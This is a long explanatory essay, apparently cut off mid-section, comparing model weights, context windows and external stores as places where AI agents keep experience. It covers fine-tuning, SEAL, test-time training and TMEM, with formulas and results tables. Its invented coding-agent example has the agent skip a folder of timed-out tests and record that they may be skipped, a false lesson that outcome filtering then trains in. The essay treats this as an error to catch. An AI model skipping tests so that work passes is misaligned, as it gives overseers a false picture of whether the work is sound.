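# Where an AI Agent's Experience Should Be Stored: Model Weights, Context or an External Store

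## Three places an agent can keep what it has learned

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a task and some text, and the model produces an action, such as a command to run or a file to open. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task ends or someone stops it. Most coding agents and customer-service agents work this way. The model is a neural network, and what it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training.

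Each run leaves a trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed, how it reasoned, what it did and how things turned out. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a trajectory as a sequence that gives, for each step, the state of the agent's surroundings, what the agent observes of that state and what it then does. The sequence ends with the final state. A real log holds less, since nobody can record the complete state of, say, a company's servers. Experience here means whatever past runs leave behind that could change the agent's later behaviour.

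### Thirty sessions, four lessons

Take an invented example. A software company sets a coding agent to work on one of its products, and over thirty sessions the agent picks up four things:

- (a) The staging database, the practice copy on which the company tests changes before customers see them, has moved to a new address.
- (b) Releasing a new version takes seven steps in a fixed order. The agent pieced the order together over several sessions and two failed releases.
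- (c) One user, Marta, wants dates written with the year first. Her colleagues don't.
- (d) The tests in one folder may be skipped.

Lesson (d) is false. The tests in that folder once timed out because of a network fault. The agent skipped them, the release went through anyway, and the agent noted that the folder could be left out. The address is a single fact that may well change again. The release procedure is a skill that is of little use with a step missing. Marta's preference should not affect anyone else's work, and lesson (d) should be deleted as soon as someone notices the error.

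Without further engineering, none of the four carries over to session thirty-one. Most agents run on a frozen model, one whose weights do not change after deployment, so the weights are the same after the thirtieth session as they were before the first. Everything the agent found out was in the context, which is all the text the model reads on one call, and a new session begins with a new context. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as natively stateless, meaning that each call is independent of every other. This holds even inside a session, where the model seems to remember what happened ten minutes ago because the program sends it the earlier text again with each call. The model builds up internal activations while it processes that text, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems typically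 discard them at the end of a request.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates the result with a debugging assistant that rediscovers the directory layout every Monday, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on final tasks designed to need something from an earlier task. Agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded in only 3–10% of the final tasks. Because the tasks were designed this way, the figure does not show how often ordinary work depends on past sessions.

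### What can differ between a new agent and an experienced one

A short formula covers the ways in which the past can get in. Write the model's output $y$ as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim p_\theta\big(y \mid c,\; R(q, S)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $c$ is the context that the program supplies regardless of retrieval (instructions, the current task and the session so far). $S$ is an external store, which can be files, a database or an index. $R$ is the retrieval procedure, which uses a query $q$ to pick entries from $S$ and add them to the model's input. These entries become part of the context too, but the formula shows them separately because they persist in $S$.

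Suppose that after thirty sessions the agent handles a request differently than a fresh copy would. Individual outputs vary by chance, but with the same weights and the same input, the model produces the same distribution over outputs. If the distribution has shifted, either the weights or the input must differ. The input consists only of what the program supplies as $c$ and what $R$ returns from $S$, so experience can affect the agent's behavior only by changing $\theta$, $c$ or $S$.

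Three cases look like exceptions to this division. The query $q$ comes from the current context, so it adds no new place. Retrieval is harder to classify, because developers can train $R$ on which entries turned out to help. *ENGRAM* (2026) compares methods by whether they update the acting model, and it does not count training a memory controller or a skill router as such an update. On this view, a trained $R$ belongs with the store, because its settings sit outside the acting model and can only change which entries arrive. The entries stay readable, but the reasons for choosing them may not be. The agent also changes the world it works in. If it edits a file in session five and opens it in session nine, the edit reaches the model as an ordinary observation, through $c$.

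A saved script fits the formula less neatly. The agent can write a program that performs the seven release steps and run it in later sessions. The model may then need only the script's name and a description of what it does. Saving the script still changes $S$, but the steps run outside the model, so the formula covers only the model's decision to run the script.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, use nearly the same equation for agents with an external memory. They stress that such memory affects behaviour through the retrieval term, not through updates to $\theta$. Du adds a second equation, in which the store's next state depends on its current state, the agent's input and actions, and the feedback the agent received. This creates a loop, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. The false lesson about the test folder could persist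 this way, because an agent that skips the folder never sees the failures that would correct it.

Researchers disagree about whether changing only $S$ counts as learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) distinguishes a "memo", which is acquired external state, from internalised memory, which is a durable change in the system that does the generating. On this account, an agent that only adds notes can get better at its work, but the model's competence without the notes stays the same. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also assumes fixed weights but considers the whole system rather than the model alone. The agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) changes because the memory it draws on has changed, even though the model has not. Both descriptions are correct, and the practical disagreement is over how well a frozen model can use a note on a task unlike anything the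 note describes, which is a question for experiments.

### What gets written, when, by whom, and how it comes back

**Weights.** Training stores experience as small adjustments to very many weights. It usually happens between sessions, as a separate job that turns trajectories into training data, although test-time training updates the weights while the model is in use. Whoever controls the weights has to do the training. If a company reaches a model only through a provider's interface, that means the provider, or a training service that the provider chooses to offer. Every call uses the weights, so the agent needs no extra step to retrieve what it has learned. After successful training, the coding agent would use the new database address without a note in its context, but a person could not find the address written anywhere in the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*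 (2026), a survey, counts weights as a place for experience only if they can still change after deployment, so what the developer put there before release does not qualify.

**Context.** Here the experience is plain text, or sometimes images or other input. It builds up during the session from the user's instructions, tool results, and the model's own reasoning and actions. The model reads the whole context on every call, so new experience takes effect on the next call. The context window limits how much the model can read, and Liang and colleagues put it at millions of tokens (word fragments) for the largest recent models. After the coding agent fails to reach the old address and finds the new one, it needs no further help to get the address right for the rest of the session. If the session fills the window, the program has to drop text or replace it with a summary, a step that the *Memory-Centric*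 survey describes as irreversible and often lossy.

**External store.** An entry in a store can be a sentence, a table row, a script or an entire trajectory. A person or the agent may write it, or a background program may condense finished trajectories into entries (consolidation into text). Du distinguishes three ways of deciding what to store: fixed rules, such as writing a summary after a set number of turns; the model's own choice, through tools that save and search; and a policy trained for the purpose. An entry can be added during a session or long afterwards, but it enters the context only when $R$ fetches it. The simplest $R$ returns the entire file at the start of every session, and more elaborate ones search for the entries that best match the current task.

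The *Memory-Centric* survey classifies memory by where it persists, not by where it appears during a call. A note fetched from a database therefore counts as external memory even while it is in the prompt, though it is easily confused with context. Under this rule, Marta's preference is kept in the external store and copied into the context whenever she makes a request.

An agent may also read a note without following it. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model treats memory files as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action for certain, users have to use a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before the tool does.

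### Forms that fall in between

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For example, a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. The model then computes with $W + BA$. An adapter belongs with $\theta$ because it changes what the model computes on every call that uses it. It is also a separate file, and detaching it restores the original model exactly. *Harness the Memory* (2026), an experimental comparison of storage methods, treats its adapter configuration as a weight change, in which a write updates the adapter and not an external store.

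Saved activations are harder to place. As a language model reads its context, it computes vectors for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. A program can save these vectors to disk and reload them so that the model need not process the same text twice. Learned vectors are also hard to place. Jiang and colleagues mention TokMem, a method that replaces long procedural prompts with trainable memory tokens. For the release procedure, it would replace the seven written steps with a few trained vectors. Gradient training produces these vectors, as it does weights, but the model takes them as input, like text.

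The surveys classify these forms differently. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, group caches and activations with adapters and weights under "parametric memory", while Hu and colleagues put hidden states in a separate category called latent memory. In the formula, saved activations and learned vectors leave $\theta$ unchanged, because they are stored in a file and enter as input. But nobody can open that file and read step four of the release procedure, so checking or correcting what the agent has learned is about as hard with these forms as with weights. The *Memory-Centric* survey adds that activations are tied to one model, so a company that switches to a newer model cannot reuse them as it could a page of notes.

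### What deployed agents do now

Most agents in use today combine a frozen model with text kept outside it. In Claude Code, a typical example, users write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, the agent writes its own notes from their corrections and preferences, and both load at the start of every conversation. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for teams that build agents, lists several variants: OpenAI can save conversation state, Claude Code and OpenClaw use files, and LangGraph keeps checkpoints of a single thread separate from stores that several threads share. *Route to Remember* (2026), which tests putting a user's memory into weights, starts from the premise that today's agents hold this memory in text, which uses tokens on every turn.

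The 2026 surveys support this, though much of their evidence concerns research. Huang and colleagues, who collected 218 papers, call the vector database (an index that finds entries by similarity of meaning) the dominant form of external memory. Hu and colleagues had earlier called explicit, readable units the most common form of agent memory overall. Du writes that production systems normally use stores that mix several formats, but his example, MemGPT, began as a research system.

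*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest thing to a measurement of what deployed agents do. It reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further training, five used supervised fine-tuning (training a released model on new examples), and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said that such training took substantial effort and had to be repeated whenever the underlying model changed version. The data come from April to November 2025, the sample grew out of the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the shares as fixed. The study also measured whether teams tuned weights, not where their agents kept experience. Most of the fine-tuning seems to have used business data that companies already had rather than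 the agents' own past runs. The share of deployed agents whose weights are trained on their own experience is therefore probably smaller than six in twenty.

### Criteria for choosing

Du lists five objectives for agent memory (utility, efficiency, adaptivity, faithfulness and governance) and observes that they pull against one another. Storing everything helps usefulness, for instance, and makes both the bills and the privacy problems worse. A similar set of five serves for comparing the weights, the context and the external store:

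- **Fidelity:** how closely the agent's later behaviour follows what the experience really contained, such as the exact database address or all seven release steps in order.
- **Cost:** the computation, money and delay needed to write a piece of experience and then to use it on every later call.
- **Editability:** how easily someone can correct or remove one piece, such as the lesson about the test folder, without disturbing the rest.
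- **Auditability:** how far a person can find out what the agent has learned, and from which run or user it came.
- **Forgetting:** what the agent loses as new experience arrives, whether older lessons or abilities that the model had before it learned any of them.

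## The case for training experience into the weights

After thirty sessions, a coding agent that keeps its lessons in a notes file has a longer file, but its model hasn't changed. People who would rather train experience into the weights see this as the main weakness of current agents. Binyan Xu, Xilin Dai and Kehuan Zhang make this argument in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, where they compare an external store to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only when its owner opens it, and the owner will think to do that only if the new situation looks enough like the old one. Someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it in any situation.

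Xu, Dai and Zhang call the agent's condition the "frozen novice problem". Whatever the agent writes down, its weights in session $t$ equal its weights at the start ($\theta_t = \theta_0$). Xu, Dai and Zhang borrow a contrast from research on physics students, in which novices sort problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sort them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy. They argue that an agent can learn to represent problems as an expert does only by changing its weights. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a model trained on physics textbooks may already sort problems as experts do. It fits best where the agent's work depends on something the developer's training data did not cover.

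Xu, Dai and Zhang think developers were right to ship external stores, since a person can inspect and delete an entry. But they object when people describe a growing store as if the model were learning.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes a similar complaint by comparing models to employees. New employees often contribute little in their first weeks. They become valuable by learning how the organisation gets things done, which mistakes to avoid and what their colleagues want. Current models do not learn on the job in this way, and Patel has given this as a leading reason for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the big laboratories do. The same problem came up in September 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the likeliest technical reason that there might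 be no superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a world in which models do well on whatever people turn into a benchmark but generalise poorly beyond it, and in which nobody solves continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning after release). He thought the failure to generalise was unlikely.

Patel's argument is strongest for the parts of a job that nobody manages to write down. Employees take notes on other parts, and the seven-step release procedure, for example, fits on half a page.

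### How many examples a frozen agent would need

Xu, Dai and Zhang also offer a theorem, which compares how much experience the two approaches need to handle new combinations of familiar things. Suppose the software company's product has $k = 100$ components, and for any two of them there is one right way to release both together. The number of pairs is

$$N = \binom{100}{2} = \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950.$$

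Each piece of experience is one pair with its right answer, and the store holds $n$ of them. If a request concerns a stored pair, the agent looks up the answer and gets it right. Otherwise retrieval fetches some other solved pairs, and the frozen model has to work out the answer from those. The theorem assumes that the model's accuracy on such unseen pairs never exceeds some cap $\bar\alpha$, which is less than 1. Accuracy over all pairs is then at most

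$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha.$$

If the target accuracy is $1-\delta$, solving for $n$ gives the number of pairs the store must hold:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\; N.$$

With 60% accuracy on unseen pairs and a target of 90%, the agent must store at least $0.3/0.4$, or three quarters, of the pairs, which comes to 3,713. It gets those right, along with 60% of the other 1,237, for an overall accuracy of just over 90%. The number of stored pairs needed grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a product with 200 components would need 14,925.

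Now suppose the right answers all follow one rule, and that the rule belongs to a family whose richness is $d$ (roughly, the number of examples that the family could fit whatever their answers were). A learner that searches this family for a rule matching its examples will, with probability $1-\beta$, reach the target after

$$n_P = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\beta)}{\delta}\right)$$

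examples. The number of components does not appear in this formula. For $d = 1$, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the expression in brackets comes to about 53. The true requirement is 53 times a constant that the $O$ notation leaves open, so nobody can set it directly against 3,713, but it stays put as the product grows.

The paper constructs a case where the gap is as wide as possible. Concepts are numbers, and the right answer for the pair $a$ and $b$ is $(ab + c) \bmod p$, where $p$ is a prime and $c$ is a constant that the agent doesn't know. One solved pair reveals $c$, which determines every other answer. Xu, Dai and Zhang assume that frozen models are bad at this arithmetic when $p$ is large, so a retrieval agent would have to store most of the pairs one by one.

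### The cap on in-context accuracy

Everything here depends on $\bar\alpha$. For the same 4,950 pairs and the same 90% target, the bound falls as the frozen model gets better at unseen pairs:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs ($\bar\alpha$) | Stored pairs needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,455 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 85% | 1,650 |
| 89% | 450 |
| 90% or more | no minimum |

Xu, Dai and Zhang concede that the theorem implies nothing about retrieval once a frozen model with its retrieved examples reaches the target on unseen pairs. They add that more examples, better retrieval, or a rule that the model infers from its context can each raise $\bar\alpha$. In the modular arithmetic case, for example, an agent that can run code could work out $c$ from one solved pair, save a one-line script and answer every other pair correctly without changing its weights.

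The revised paper gives less reason to expect a cap than an earlier version did. Its appendix proves that a cap exists when the answers follow no pattern, because solved pairs then reveal nothing about the rest, but in that case training can't help with unseen pairs either. When the answers do follow a pattern, the proof holds only if the candidate rules disagree on enough pairs and the solved examples leave real doubt about which rule is right. Outside those conditions, Xu, Dai and Zhang say that the cap has to be measured. They expect a low one in fields that the model's original training missed, such as clinical protocols published after it, one company's legal conventions or specialised engineering standards. That seems plausible, but it applies to a particular model in a particular field, and the next model may do better without any of the agent's experience in its weights.

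The comparison also idealises the learner. The formula for $n_P$ describes a learner that already knows which family the rule belongs to and picks a member that fits. Fine-tuning a language model on fifty solved pairs may instead make it memorise those pairs without changing its answers to the rest. The theorem therefore assumes a weakness in the frozen model and a strength in the learner, so I read it as showing what training could achieve if both assumptions held, not as evidence that fine-tuning achieves it.

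Xu, Dai and Zhang say they have no experiment on a leading model that gives retrieval and training equal computation, but they describe one. An agent works in a field for many sessions, meeting each concept only in isolation, and then takes a test on combinations of those concepts. The experiment compares four agents built on the same base model: one retrieves past episodes, one retrieves written rules, one trains on its experience, and one does both retrieval and training. All four get the same examples, tokens and computing time, and each takes the test with and without its notes. If a frozen agent consistently matches one that updates its weights, Xu, Dai and Zhang accept that their claim about performance is false for that field.

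### Periodic fine-tuning, step by step

The simplest way to put experience into weights is to train on it at intervals, such as every week. The program first has to log every trajectory, including what the model read, what it did, what the tools returned and how the task ended. It should also record which user and run each trajectory came from. Xu, Dai and Zhang make this provenance a condition of any safe pipeline, because without it nobody can trace a bad lesson to its source after training.

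Next, someone filters the logs by outcome, keeping a trajectory if the tests passed, the release went through or the user accepted the result. This takes little work, but it keeps some misleading trajectories and discards some useful ones. The session in which the coding agent skipped a folder of tests ended in a successful release, so the filter keeps it and the model trains on the false lesson. The filter discards the two failed releases, from which the agent worked out the right order of steps, unless someone turns them into corrected examples.

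The surviving trajectories then have to become training samples. One option is to use each step of the log as a sample, with everything the model had read so far as the input and its next action as the target. Another is to have a model write questions and answers about what happened, such as "Where is the staging database?" followed by the new address. In two experiments described below, a model learned almost nothing it could use later from training on raw text, while training on questions, answers or restatements drawn from the same text worked much better.

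After that comes the objective. The standard supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. Setting $m_t = 0$ on tool outputs keeps the agent from learning to imitate error messages. Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the agent's own successful actions.

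Context distillation works from a written memory $M$, such as the agent's notes file. The model with the memory in its context acts as a teacher, and training adjusts a copy to give the same outputs without the memory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid M, x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is an answer from the teacher, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The teacher's weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed.

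Suppose the new database address is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 95% with the note in its context and 2% without it. The supervised loss on that token starts at $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ and reaches zero only when the probability is 100%. The distillation loss starts at about 3.5 and reaches zero at 95%, so the trained model ends up as uncertain as the teacher, the model with the note. Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the frozen model with its notes gets 60% of unseen component pairs right, distilling its answers to those pairs also trains the model on the wrong 40%. To do better than the frozen model with its notes, the model has to train on pairs whose answers someone has checked.

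Distillation also depends on the choice of requests $x$. If the training requests all come from Marta, who wants the year first in her dates, the loss doesn't penalize the model for writing everyone's dates that way.

Training on new data alone can damage abilities that the model had before, which is the problem of catastrophic forgetting. The usual precaution is to mix in older data and minimise

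$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old material counts. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually lacks the original training data, so it has to use a substitute, such as general text or the model's own earlier outputs.

Before release, the team tests the new version on recent tasks held out of training and on a fixed set of old tasks. The tests on recent tasks should run with the notes removed, because otherwise a good score may come from the notes rather than the weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang want an automatic block on any update that lowers usefulness, retention of old abilities or resistance to attack. They also want numbered checkpoints, so the team can return to an earlier model, and they would put lasting updates in adapters that have a narrow scope and can be switched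 off.

The team then deploys the new weights and starts logging again. If the staging database moves the next day, the model will confidently give the old address until the next round of training, unless it has a note with the new one.

Xu, Dai and Zhang have doubts about the middle of this pipeline, citing interpretability research which found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning mostly changes how a model retrieves knowledge it already has. One study estimated that 90% of the parameter updates contributed nothing to new knowledge. The three therefore favour editing the weights that hold particular facts, or training on cleaned-up traces of the agent's own work. If the research is right, a model can look better after fine-tuning because it uses old knowledge more readily. Testing it on facts from after its release would show whether it had learned anything new.

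### A model that writes its own training data

Turning logs into good training samples takes judgement, and Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to train that judgement into the model. Their method, SEAL, gives the model a new passage and asks it to write a "self-edit", a list of several implications of the passage. A short round of fine-tuning trains a LoRA adapter on both the passage and the self-edit, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

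The model learns to write better self-edits through an outer loop of reinforcement learning. In each round, it writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and tests it, then trains the model to produce more self-edits like the one that helped most for each passage. This is the same outcome filter, but the outcome is how well the model does after the update. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms but found the training unstable.

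The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly without the passage in its context. For the right-hand column, the model was trained on 200 passages in a single run and then tested on all 974 questions about them.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
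|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the bare passage did not help. Restating the content accounted for much of the gain, and the outer loop added seven points for single passages but under three for the set of 200. A seven-billion-weight model eventually wrote better training data for itself than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, wrote for it.

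The accuracy is still low for anything an agent must get right. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the frozen model understands its passages when they are in context. Even with the best self-edits, the trained model answered fewer than half the questions correctly from its weights, and it could already answer a third before training. A coding agent that recalled its staging address this unreliably would do better to read it from the note.

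A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver infers a transformation of coloured grids from a few examples. Here the self-edit specified the training recipe: which rotated or resized copies of the examples to add, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a right answer, against 20% before reinforcement learning and none when the examples were only in the model's context. But the test set had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked only puzzles that this model could solve after training with the best recipe, which is why their upper baseline scores 100%.

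SEAL's speed is one limit for agents. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 in a single round would take two to three hours if they ran one after another. SEAL also needs ready-made test questions for each piece of new material, which an agent's ordinary work doesn't provide. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the material in context. When they applied self-edits in sequence, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Another restriction is SEAL's fixed instruction to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model writes its own templates for self-edits instead.

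### Updating weights while reading

With weekly training, there is a delay between when an agent encounters a fact and when that fact is trained into its weights. Test-time training removes this delay by taking gradient steps during use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) compare it to how people remember their first machine learning lecture. Years later, they have forgotten the lecturer's first word, but the intuition they gained still helps them. The researchers want a model to treat a long text the same way, by compressing it into its weights instead of keeping every word available.

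The update during use, called the inner loop, is ordinary language-model training on the text that the model is reading. The model predicts each token, and the loss $\ell_t(W)$ is the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. After every batch of $b$ tokens, the weights $W$ take one step:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

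The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody supplies labels, because the next token of the text is the label.

On its own this works poorly. Tandon and colleagues demonstrate this on a deliberately crippled model that can see only the previous token, so that anything it knows about earlier text must have come through the weight updates. Starting from normally trained weights, the inner loop barely improved it. The reason is that ordinary training looks for weights that are good as they stand, while this procedure needs weights that become good after a few updates. The outer loop therefore trains the starting point $W_0$ for exactly that purpose, by minimising

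$$\mathcal{L}(W_0; X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

over many training texts $X$ of length $T$. Each prediction in this sum uses weights that the inner loop has already updated. To improve $W_0$, the outer loop has to differentiate through those updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. With a starting point trained this way, the crippled model did almost as well as one with full attention, the standard mechanism that lets a model consult every earlier token directly.

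The full system, TTT-E2E, keeps attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens and takes one inner step for every 1,000 tokens, so it takes 128 steps on a text of 128,000 tokens. The steps change only the MLP layers (which process each position separately) in the last quarter of the network. Tandon and colleagues added a second MLP layer that stays fixed beside each of these, to protect what the model learned before release. When they updated only one or three of the 24 layers, the method stopped keeping up on longer texts. Updating six worked about as well as updating twelve.

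Tandon and colleagues trained models of three billion weights on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and its advantage did not shrink as the texts grew longer. The same network with only the 8,000-token window did worst of all at the longest length, so the updates carried something forward. But they don't explain the whole lead over full attention, because part of it is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update has happened. Tandon and colleagues suspect that the starting weights have an easier task, since they need to suit only the next stretch of text. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed text 2.7 times faster than full attention because its work per token stays constant. Training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers spend most of their training computation.

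An agent's designer should look most closely at exact recall. In one test, the experimenters hid a passkey in a long irrelevant text and asked for it at the end. At 128,000 tokens, full attention found the passkey 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%, no better than the sliding window alone. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, the scores were 64% and 3%. Tandon and colleagues expected this, because compression drops details that look irrelevant. An agent could lose a new database address in the middle of a long log for the same reason.

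The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting memory. Every text starts from the same $W_0$, and the model uses the updated weights only for that text. For the coding agent to start session thirty-one with what it learned in session thirty, its program would have to save the updated layers and reload them. The experiments don't show what happens after thirty sessions of accumulated updates.

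### An agent that trains itself during a task

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) brings test-time training closer to agent work. Its system, TMEM, runs an agent on a base model with weights $\theta_0$ plus an adapter $\Delta_t$, which starts at zero and changes during the task. When the context reaches a set length (between about 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark), the program prompts the model to write question-and-answer pairs covering the session. It trains the adapter on those pairs for five passes, then empties the context without carrying over a summary. From then on the agent acts with $\theta_0 + \Delta_t$, and later rounds continue training the same adapter.

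The update has to be quick, so TMEM keeps it small. It trains only $B$, one of the two thin matrices in a LoRA adapter, and fixes the other, $A$, in advance, using the directions in which the base model's weight matrix is strongest. The adapter has rank 6 and covers only the feed-forward layers in the last four blocks. Ren and colleagues found that this choice of $A$ scored 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than a random one on their main measure, and that training $A$ as well added almost nothing.

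The outer training is reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The reward depends only on the final answer, but it trains both the ordinary steps of the task and the writing of question-and-answer pairs. A base model that writes useful pairs gets a more useful adapter, answers better, and earns a higher reward. Unlike Tandon and colleagues, Ren and colleagues do not differentiate through the adapter updates. They treat the resulting adapter as fixed and adjust only how the model acts.

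Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers compared TMEM with agents that keep no memory, rewrite a running summary, or retrieve notes from an external store. The F1 scores below are for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S contain questions about long conversation histories, and in the search task the agent answers four separate questions by searching.

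| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | Search, four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 3.5 | 19.3 |
| Running summary | 24.3 | 31.7 | 25.2 |
| External store with retrieval | 20.9 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| TMEM | 26.8 | 41.9 | 26.4 |

TMEM's ten-point lead on LongMemEval-S is large, but its lead on search is one point, which Ren and colleagues call directional. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, TMEM and retrieval tied on LoCoMo at 25.7. Reinforcement learning improved every system, and TMEM gained the most, about five points on each conversation benchmark compared with about three for the others. On the four-question search task, it raised TMEM's score to 31.5, more than four points ahead of the best text-based rival.

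The adapter's training data mattered more than its initialisation. When Ren and colleagues trained it on the raw text of the session, the 4B model scored 10.4 on LongMemEval-S. Training on free-form summaries raised the score to 35.4, and training on question-and-answer pairs raised it to 41.2. Training on bare passages also failed in SEAL, which used different data.

I have two reservations about the headline result. First, on the two conversation benchmarks, the instructions for writing memory include the question that the agent will have to answer at the end. According to the paper's equations, the summary agent also sees the question, so the comparison between the two agents may be fair. But an agent in real use doesn't know in session five what it will be asked in session thirty-one, and choosing what to keep is much of the difficulty. Second, no experiment gives the frozen model the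 same question-and-answer pairs as text. Good pairs might help just as much in a notes file, in which case the lead over summaries would show that the agent writes better notes, not that weights are a better place to store them.

TMEM's results are weaker on CL-Bench, which tests whether a model can apply rules and knowledge that it finds in its context. Ren and colleagues selected 289 tasks that a larger model had at least partly solved, and on these the 8B model scored 33.9% with TMEM and 32.2% with no memory. On the full set of 1,899 tasks, every method scored between 4% and 5.2%. These are the results most relevant to Xu, Dai and Zhang's claim, which is about new uses of what the agent has learned, and a gain of under two points on a selected subset is weak support for it.

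### What companies run

Of these methods, only periodic fine-tuning has clear signs of commercial use, though the teams that Pan and colleagues found doing it seem to have trained mostly on existing business data. A company that retrains one shared model on logs pooled from many users does move experience into weights, but no single agent keeps its own experience separate.

No company is publicly known to run SEAL, TTT-E2E or TMEM in a deployed agent. All three teams report laboratory experiments on models with eight billion weights or fewer. Some of the TMEM team work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models they used. Xu, Dai and Zhang are strong advocates of this kind of learning, but they advise builders to keep retrieval as the working memory until a proposed weight update has passed checks on what it retains, what it breaks and how well it resists attack.

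## The case for keeping experience in the context window

A weight update that has to pass checks like these takes effect long after the experience behind it. Until then the agent's weights are frozen, so it can learn during a session only through in-context learning, where a frozen model does a task better because of what its context contains.

### How a frozen model learns from what it reads

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, a standard model runs a computation called attention over the whole context so far, and repeats it in layer after layer. Each layer turns every token $i$ into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and turns the current position $t$ into a query $q_t$. It then compares the query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

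$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The shares $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to one, and a token gets a larger share the more closely its key matches the query. When the agent is about to write a connection command, the query can match keys from the line that gives the new address, and the values from that line carry the address into the output. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values belong to $\theta$ and stay fixed, while the set of keys and values grows with every token.

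When an agent's experience stays in the context window, nobody has to decide in advance which text matters, because the model computes an attention score for every earlier token at every step. A log line that looked irrelevant when it was recorded can help answer a question later. But the context doesn't persist between sessions, so the program has to supply the text again if a later session needs it.

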